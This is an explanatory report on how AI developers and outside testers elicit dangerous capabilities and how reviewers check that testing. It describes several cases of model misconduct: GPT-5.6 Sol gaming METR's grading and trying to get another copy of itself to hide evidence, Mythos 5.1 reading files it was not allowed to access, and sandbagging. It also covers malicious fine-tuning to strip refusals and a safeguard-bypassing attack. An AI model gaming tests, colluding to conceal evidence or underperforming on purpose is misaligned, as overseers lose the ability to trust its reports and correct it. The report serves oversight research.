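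A developer could comply in form only by installing the scaffold but leaving its web access or memory switched off. A regulator could prevent this by publishing a dated list of scaffolds with their required settings. The list would need frequent updates, and it would still set only a minimum, because the developer may have better tools of its own. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* notes that companies sometimes have model versions specialised for a field and don't seem to test them. A good rule would cover those versions too.

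### Registering the stopping rule beforehand

A developer could commit in advance to when it will stop looking for better methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends registering the plan before testers start setting up the model. It also recommends that testers log what they changed at each step, why, and how it affected the results. A verifier could then compare the dated plan with the logs.

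The plan should specify when to stop testing, but not every prompt. For example, Heron's developer might promise to stop only after five new ideas in a row have each added less than 2 points on practice tasks. However, it could satisfy this rule by rewording the same prompt five times. Two verifiers would agree on the count but might disagree on whether the five ideas were really different. The developer could also experiment privately first and register a rule it already knows Heron will pass.

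Five ideas may also be too few. If each new idea has a 10% chance of producing a large gain, the chance that the first five all fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The developer would have to try 29 ideas to bring the chance of missing every gain below 5%. Registration prevents a developer from changing its rule after seeing the results, but outsiders still can't tell whether the rule was strict enough, because nobody knows the true rate for a new model.

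Registration also does little for outsiders if the rule stays secret, as with OpenAI's undisclosed warning levels for its automated tests.

### Adding a margin for later improvements

A safety margin allows for methods that people will discover after release. A verifier only has to subtract the developer's score from the threshold and see whether the gap is large enough. The developer could make this check meaningless by raising its threshold from 50% to 55% and then announcing a five-point margin.

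Part of the margin can come from the budget curve. If the cost of tokens halves every year, the same money buys twice as many, which raises the score by 3.6 points on Heron's curve. An attacker whose budget is enough to score 44% today could score 50% with the same budget in about 20 months. Under these assumptions, the expiry date that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for test results should fall well before then.

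Gains from better scaffolds and further training are harder to predict. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times. That suggests a large margin, but nobody can convert it into points on Heron's test without knowing how training compute affects scores on it. The Forum thinks developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains when a new model is only a small improvement, but may need more experiments after a big jump. If users raised the previous model's score by 9 points in the year after its release, a regulator could reasonably require a margin of at least 9 points for a similar successor, but the margin for a very different model would be mostly a guess.

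### What a regulator could require now

A regulator could combine the parts of these standards that verifiers can already check. For Heron, the rule might read:

> The developer tests a version of the model that does not refuse, using every scaffold on the regulator's list and at least one of its own. It makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with as many tokens per attempt as the regulator's chosen attacker could afford. It reports the score at each tenfold step in budget and the gain from the last doubling. If the score is still rising, the developer may not claim that the model is below the threshold for any larger budget.

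Two verifiers with the logs and invoices should nearly always reach the same verdict under this rule. The two-day test with one prompt and no debugger would clearly fail. The rule would not catch a developer that had put little effort into its own scaffold, so someone with hacking experience would still have to review the scaffold.

The regulator would also have to choose the tasks, the margin and, most importantly, which attacker to assume. From the same logs, the developer could claim that Heron's 44% is below the threshold for an attacker with 100 million tokens per attempt, but not for one with 1 billion. The developer shouldn't choose the attacker, because it benefits from assuming one with fewer tokens. The regulator may also choose wrongly, but if it publishes its choice, critics can point out that a billion tokens might cost only a few hundred dollars.

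## Whether outside testers find capability that developers missed

A developer could follow such a rule fully and still miss an ability that a better tester would find. Readers can gauge how often this happens by comparing scores that outsiders have published with earlier ones for the same model or the same tasks. The few such comparisons cover hacking, mathematics, software work and puzzle games. Some outsiders measured far higher scores than the original testers, and some measured lower ones. In one important case, the outsiders couldn't settle on a score.

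### Two early hacking tests

In 2024, Meta published a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave a model a program's source code and asked for one input that would break it. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an attempt that almost worked.

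Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe Naptime, the scaffold that Project Zero used instead. It gave models room to reason, a code browser, a debugger and a way to run scripts, and it checked their answers automatically. The team first repeated the test with Meta's prompt and got similar scores, then ran the same models in Naptime. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 means that it passed every task:

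| Tasks | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, corrected version | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tasks, a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Most of the gain on these tasks came from the scaffold. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit, while a single attempt with the Naptime scaffold scored 0.71.

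The gain on memory corruption was smaller than Project Zero's headline rise from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.24 was the top score in Meta's paper, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 there, and better crash detection doubled that to 0.32 before the model got any new tools. Some tasks also had an unintended easy solution, so Project Zero removed it and published the lower results. With the same crash detection and 20 attempts on both sides, Naptime raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55.

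Project Zero under-elicited some models too. Its buffer overflow prompt left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. When the team added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 with 20 attempts. On the same tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored only 0.21 with Naptime, against 0.19 with Meta's prompt, perhaps partly because of the same omission. A tester who tried Naptime only on that model might have concluded that tools don't help.

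Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported another large gap in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). Google DeepMind had found that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%) from InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level. Palisade solved 81 of 85 (95%) using OpenAI's models. The two sets of puzzles overlapped heavily, but because the models differed, the gap is only weak evidence that DeepMind had under-elicited Gemini.

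The comparisons within Palisade's own runs are more useful. With a basic scaffold and one attempt at each puzzle, GPT-4o solved 26, or about 30%. With ten attempts, it solved 43. With a better scaffold and five attempts, it solved 79, and it reached 81 when a stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning. The better scaffold made the model write down its thinking before each action, let it take 30 steps instead of 10, and had more tools installed.

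Palisade then removed the scaffold's features one at a time. Each removal reduced the number of puzzles solved by at most 8, far fewer than the whole scaffold had added. Outsiders who learn that a developer's scaffold lacked one feature therefore can't easily estimate how much its absence lowered the score.

Some of the puzzles may also have been in the models' training data. Palisade's agent still got nine right when told to submit answers without solving anything. Excluding those nine, the score would be at least 72 of 85, but the team couldn't rule out that memory had helped with others.

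### A vendor's result without a matching baseline

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model did about as well as the older o3 on hacking puzzles and couldn't complete any of its simulated network attacks unaided. About a week later, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, reported much stronger performance in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025). In XBOW's scaffold, GPT-5 passed 79% of the company's internal benchmark, compared with 55% for a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The GPT-5 agent also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

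These figures compare different models in the same scaffold. To show how much GPT-5 gained from the scaffold, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 with and without it on the same tasks, preferably OpenAI's. De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment, and quote OpenAI's warning that better scaffolds could substantially raise the results.

XBOW's report gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's tests could tell a stronger hacking model from a weaker one. But XBOW gives no benchmark score for o3, the model OpenAI had compared with GPT-5, and says only that it had gained little from using o3. The company also admits that its automatic checker wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's exploits for one type of flaw. XBOW had a product to sell, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test because the benchmark was private.

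### Outsiders who scored lower than the developer

In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of the mathematics problems in FrontierMath. The following April, the research institute Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems had changed in the meantime. Business Ghana describes OpenAI's figure as probably an upper bound and quotes the company's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

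Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the gap came from differences in the model version, the computing budget or the problems. Epoch's result was fair evidence of what the public could do with o3 at ordinary settings, but a regulator who read it as o3's limit would have been misled. Epoch also wasn't fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems. The funding evidently didn't stop Epoch from publishing an unflattering score in this case.

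The cause of the gap is much clearer for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the scaffold of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

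ARC Prize had used a plain scaffold so that every company's model faced the same conditions. According to The Decoder, its co-founder François Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were general-purpose and available to all customers. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it on its semi-private games with both the plain scaffold and one that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the plain scaffold and 99.9% with the other. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

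The plain scaffold also cost more, about $26,000 for its best result compared with $19,000 for the other scaffold, so a tester can't assume that high spending means strong elicitation. These games don't measure a dangerous ability, but an outsider who tested hacking with the same plain scaffold could underestimate the model by just as much and wrongly confirm a developer's low score.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

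Outside testers can have good access and still fail to get a dependable score, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. METR ran its usual software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the rules of the task instead of solving it. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol found information about hidden tests that METR would use to grade it, and on another, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

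METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each choice has a fault. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

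The test also had few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement, and said the highest was far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. It also said that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may have caused part of the difficulty.

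METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research, couldn't fully automate AI research, and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a weak check on elicitation. If OpenAI had under-elicited the model in those other tests, METR could have underestimated its capabilities too.

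### Evaluations that don't repeat the developer's test

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a well-known AI research competition and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. METR states that it didn't set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the evaluation can't confirm or refute an Anthropic threshold decision, whatever the scores.

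For some capabilities, the developer may not have a test score for outsiders to beat. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Outsiders can question such a survey, but they can't check it as they would a test, by rerunning it with a better scaffold.

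METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presents new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. People have to judge such work, so it is harder for a model to cheat an automatic scorer, but two teams of judges could score the same work differently.

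Government testers' results are also hard to compare with developers' results. The AI Security Institute's work on token budgets and the institutes' joint exercise on Llama 3.1 both compared the testers' runs with one another, not with a developer's score.

OpenAI reports that the Institute's experts found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards and got prohibited hacking content from the model for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. This is evidence that outsiders can break a developer's safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do without them.

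### What caused the gaps

A comparison isolates the effect of elicitation only if the model and tasks stay the same.

| Comparison | Same model? | Same tasks? | Lower and higher result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Project Zero, buffer overflow | Yes | Yes | 0.05 and 1.00 | Scaffold, then attempts |
| DeepMind and Palisade | No | Mostly | 29% and 95% | Model, scaffold and attempts |
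| XBOW's two agents | No | Yes, XBOW's own | 55% and 79% | Model |
| Epoch and OpenAI on o3 | Different versions | Partly | About 10% and over 25% | Version, budget and problems |
| ARC Prize and OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | 13.3% and 38.3% | Scaffold |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | 11.3 and over 270 hours | Scoring of cheating |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the scaffold. Project Zero and OpenAI each changed it while keeping the model and tasks the same, and both saw scores rise sharply. Extra attempts also helped, but they made little difference on the buffer overflow tasks until the model had suitable tools. Scoring caused the widest disagreement, by overstating success. Refusals were not the main cause of any of these gaps.

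None of the six cases clearly shows an outsider beating a developer's own score for a dangerous ability. Project Zero beat the score from Meta's test of OpenAI's model, but Meta was also an outsider. On ARC-AGI-3, the developer beat the outsider. Palisade and XBOW used different models from the ones in the lower results. SecureBio's retest of o3 comes closer. It found an advantage over o1 that OpenAI's easier format had hidden, but it used slightly different questions and a different scoring rule. The six cases are good evidence that a weak set-up can hide a large ability, but poor evidence of how often this happens in developers' safety tests.

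### Striking gaps are more likely to be published

People who find a large gap have more reason to write about it than people who get the same score as the developer. Suppose outsiders make 40 comparisons and find a large gap in four of them. If they publish those four but only six of the other 36, large gaps will appear in 40% of the published comparisons, even though they occurred in only 10% of all the comparisons made.

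The publishers also had a stake in the results. XBOW was advertising its platform, OpenAI wanted a better score on a prominent leaderboard, and Palisade used its result to call for stronger tests of risky abilities. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and Project Zero and Palisade both published evidence that weakened their own main claims. But the share of published comparisons that show a large gap isn't a reliable estimate of how often developers under-elicit.

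METR's routine reports are a useful correction because they include undramatic results. In November 2025, for instance, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer, and says it accepts no payment for the work.

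Confidentiality can bias the record the other way by hiding gaps that would embarrass the developer. OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks if they relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator could reduce both biases by requiring outsiders to register each comparison before they start and to publish at least the two scores, whatever the result.

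### Whether any result changed a threshold decision

As far as is publicly known, none of these results changed a developer's conclusion about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement. XBOW didn't dispute OpenAI's view that GPT-5 was below the threshold for high cyber risk. In the year's best-known threshold decision, on Astra, OpenAI itself announced the evidence and the conclusion.

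Outside findings can also reach a developer without affecting its decision. Anthropic reports that a partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

The clearest changes after these comparisons were to the outside testers' methods. ARC Prize now reports scores from both scaffolds, and METR has added longer tasks. These changes should make the next outside score easier to interpret, but they don't correct a developer's decision.

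One reason decisions did not change is that the largest gaps appeared on easy tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on buffer overflows came from small artificial programs that always contained a flaw. Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Palisade's puzzles were for high-school students. A developer could have missed all of that ability and still been right that its model was below a threshold for serious attacks.

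Tasks hard enough to mark such a threshold would be a better check on developers' decisions. But these tasks are fewer and take longer, and a few cheating attempts can change the result, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

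## Whether reviewers can judge a developer's testing from its own records

Outsiders are least able to repeat the hardest tests. Some need weeks of training on a large cluster of processors, and for some abilities the developer may have no test left that is hard enough for its model to fail. Outsiders can still do a methodology review, which judges the developer's methods and records, but they see only what the developer shows them.

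METR has reviewed a training experiment at OpenAI, Anthropic's argument about risk, and OpenAI's written answers to questions about GPT-5 and later models. Most public information about these reviews comes from METR and the two companies, so it may be biased in their favor.

### gpt-oss: reviewing a test before the final run

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it. Testing only the released version would have been misleading, because that version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats simply by refusing to answer.

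*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's solution, malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The biology version beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. The hacking version never beat o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below it too.

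OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who studies AI hacking agents, to review the method. METR lists what they received: an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. They also had an hour to question the researchers. The early results and transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method, so the reviewers could point out flaws before OpenAI ran the main experiments. But METR's list includes no transcripts from gpt-oss itself, which would have helped show why that model failed.

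OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that adding back material filtered out of the original training data might raise the scores. A reviewer who thought the test needed six months of data collection by experts could not have recommended it. The time limit probably made OpenAI more likely to act on the advice, but it restricted the reviewers to improving a test within a fixed schedule, which is a smaller job than deciding whether the test was good enough.

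### What OpenAI changed

METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

That makes 8 of 17 recommendations, though METR reports that OpenAI says it incorporated 9. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a joint figure of 11 of 22 for all the reviewers.

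Much of METR's advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a better ProtocolQA score might push a model over the High threshold. At METR's request, OpenAI checked that the test was sound and trained the model on material that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test had overstated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also built a new troubleshooting test from procedures that had never appeared online.

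Other changes made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI published scores for a version trained only to stop refusing, which separates the effect of refusals from that of the biology training. It also showed how scores changed with more attempts. In biology, letting several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They point out that a well-funded attacker could afford this when searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

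OpenAI declined three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to use best-of-N sampling in every test. OpenAI replied that it had already run some of these experiments and expected little from repeating them all. That is plausible, since none of the extra methods it tried on hacking puzzles added more than four percentage points. But OpenAI was relying on its own forecast, which the reviewers could not check by running the tests themselves.

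### A threshold that reviewers couldn't see

METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what result would count as High. METR had asked for clear criteria and the reasons for them, and OpenAI answered that the decision was holistic, as its framework says. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share the figures, the reasoning or how it had registered the thresholds.

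The model card gives two expert baselines for ProtocolQA, a median score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%. All the models tested scored below both, so the choice of baseline made no difference this time. But if a later model scored 48%, it would beat only the median, and outsiders couldn't tell which baseline OpenAI had promised to act on. OpenAI does name an indicative threshold for its new troubleshooting test, the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%. Because the final decision is holistic, though, a model could pass that threshold without OpenAI having to classify it as High.

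METR suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. That seems a modest request, because even if OpenAI had a reason to keep its thresholds secret, it could have published a hash of them in advance and shown them to the reviewers afterwards.

One safety researcher who tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss thought OpenAI had chosen reasonable experts but couldn't tell what they thought of the final interpretation of the results. The researcher considered the elicitation reasonable for a low or moderate effort, but still saw perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High in biology. A critic with laboratory experience objected that written tests miss manual skills, such as using a pipette without contaminating a sample. Others thought the model was less capable than people would conclude from its scores,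 because it did badly on unfamiliar tests.

The first criticism most weakens any claim that the review validated OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI hadn't asked METR to decide whether its criteria were valid, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI's adoption of 11 recommendations shows that the test improved, but not whether the reviewers thought the improved test ruled out High. OpenAI could have asked each reviewer that question and published the answers.

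METR published its own account in October 2025, over two months after the release, when nobody could have recalled the weights. OpenAI had asked METR to remove a comparison to an earlier draft, and the published account did not include it.

### Opus 4.6: an argument built on 16 opinions

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on the company's survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found problems that only someone who had seen the survey questions could notice.

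The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, so staff had to guess the result of elicitation that nobody had done yet. The most sceptical answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have received 16 reassuring answers, even though a 40% chance is far from "very low".

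Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card (its published account of the tests) that five of the 16 participants didn't choose that answer at first. The company contacted them by direct message and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer. METR (2026) rated this miscount as a significant issue in its original review.

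The way Anthropic followed up matters more than the one missing answer. It questioned the people whose answers implied high risk, but made no similar effort to check whether any of the other 11 had misunderstood in the opposite direction. Corrections could therefore only lower the apparent risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations, not the messages, and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

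The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a higher risk level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic's report also left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffold improvements. METR called this a minor issue, but the word is important for elicitation because a model that can't do a job with a modestly improved scaffold might do it after a year of engineering.

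METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions well, and especially that they could estimate how much a model they had spent little time with would improve with better elicitation. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge how much AI helps with their own work. But those programmers overrated the AI, so the trial gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated theirs.

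A sample of 16 is also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

METR found gaps in Anthropic's argument as well as its evidence. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why dangerous automation would reach AI research first. It also treated full automation as the point where the danger begins, although progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only set the direction.

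### A sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone.

A reviewer working before release would not have had those months of public use to draw on. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already widely available. Without outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some of the faults as critical if the answers weren't good enough. METR received more than the public did, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and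 examples of the model's mistakes. This material lowered its estimate of the risk, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company.

The result points to a difficulty with Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to put the burden of proof on the developer. METR found Anthropic's justification inadequate, so a strict regulator might have withdrawn a model that METR itself considered safe on this point. Supporters of the rule could answer that it would have given Anthropic a reason to run a better survey. That would have taken little effort, since METR suggested asking more people, using neutral wording, and letting them enter any percentage or choose an option such as "<1% chance".

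METR prepared two versions of its review, the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and restore the word "modest". These corrections to the report came too late to affect the release, and neither would have made the survey itself more informative. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the next Risk Report, in August 2026, but hadn't done so.

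### Asking the developer what it knows

When METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it used a written "assurance checklist" to ask OpenAI's staff whether they knew of anything that would make the results misleading, such as a far better scaffold. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. The exact wording stayed confidential, but Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

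METR gave a fuller account in November 2025, when it used the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The first two columns below summarise what METR needed to assume and what OpenAI asserted. The third suggests records that reviewers could use to test each assertion.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training hadn't made the model hide relevant information | It hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise misaligned reasoning | Training data and reward rules |
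| The model was not unusually good at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and its reasoning was no harder to monitor than METR would assume | Compute records; internal monitoring tests |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI knew | It knew of no contradictory evidence, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Logs of internal tests; staff interviews |
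| The model had no easy way to sabotage the evidence | OpenAI didn't rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical task | Access logs |
| METR's forecast of the next six months was reasonable | Confidential information | Not public |

The assertion about techniques and tools is the most useful for judging elicitation, because it directly addresses what outsiders don't know. It also puts the developer's answer on record, so a developer that denies having a better scaffold can't later claim that nobody asked.

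Suppose that in 20 of 100 evaluations the developer has a much better method that it hasn't mentioned. If most of these omissions are oversights, a direct question might uncover 15 of them. The other 85 developers would answer that they had nothing to add, and 5 of those answers, about 6%, would be false. But if all 20 developers meant to hide the method, they would deny having it, and the question would achieve nothing. A checklist is therefore much more likely to uncover a method that a developer forgot to mention than one it is hiding.

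OpenAI's wording also allows for omissions. A tool that raised a score from 44% to 51% might not count as a drastic improvement, even though it would put Heron above its 50% threshold. And OpenAI could only share techniques it knew about.

METR tested the assertions indirectly where it could. It ran the model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and estimated a time horizon of under an hour, compared with 162 minutes in its own scaffold on a slightly different set of tasks. It also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Both results fit OpenAI's claim that it wasn't holding back a much better method, but neither test could have revealed a tool METR didn't know about. METR states that it hadn't verified OpenAI's assertions and assumed they were true.

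During the same evaluation, OpenAI warned METR on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR's draft report was due at OpenAI two days later. Without the warning, METR might never have discovered the problem and could have published a low score from a faulty model. The warning is some evidence that OpenAI was cooperating in good faith, though a company that discloses a bug could still keep its best methods secret.

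### From one model to a whole company

METR's next *Progress Report* (2025) explains that after GPT-5, METR decided to assess whole companies as well as single models, partly using information it asks the companies to provide. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about those models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving. When OpenAI later asked METR to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire.

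The wider scope helps with elicitation because a company may get more out of a model in daily work than in a formal test. If engineers routinely give a model tasks it supposedly can't do, the test was too weak. A reviewer who asks only about the test would miss this.

Reviewers who ask more questions still have to trust the developer. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these. But a later model with fewer recorded incidents may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

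### What each review could detect and change

| Review | Could detect | Had to assume | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Poorly matched training data, faulty tests, missing figures on refusals | OpenAI made and ran the changes as described | Better tests and a clearer paper; no known effect on the release |
| Opus 4.6 | Leading questions, a miscounted answer, gaps in the argument | Anthropic's summaries of its follow-ups were accurate | METR expected corrections to the report; the model was already public |
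| GPT-5 checklist and its successors | Answers that conflicted with METR's own results | OpenAI's answers were true and complete | METR had more confidence in its results; no known effect on OpenAI's tests or releases |

Only the gpt-oss review is known to have changed the developer's tests, and it was the only one in which reviewers saw the method before the final run. The best time to review a test is therefore while the developer is still planning it. Within minutes of reading the plan for Heron's two-day test, a competent reviewer would have asked for a debugger. The developer could then have added one for a few thousand dollars, whereas after the release it would have had to admit that its published score was wrong.

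A review of the plan can't show whether the developer followed it, so reviewers should also get the transcripts after testing. They should ask in writing whether any other set-up scored higher, and compare the answer with computing records. None of the three reviews combined all these steps. For Anthropic's survey, the equivalent would have been reading the questions before the staff saw them and the direct messages afterwards.

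Some assurances remain hard to test even with complete records and an honest developer. For example, OpenAI's staff can know that they never directly trained a model to hide its reasoning, but the model might still have learned to hold back without anyone intending it.

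## Whether deliberate underperformance can be detected

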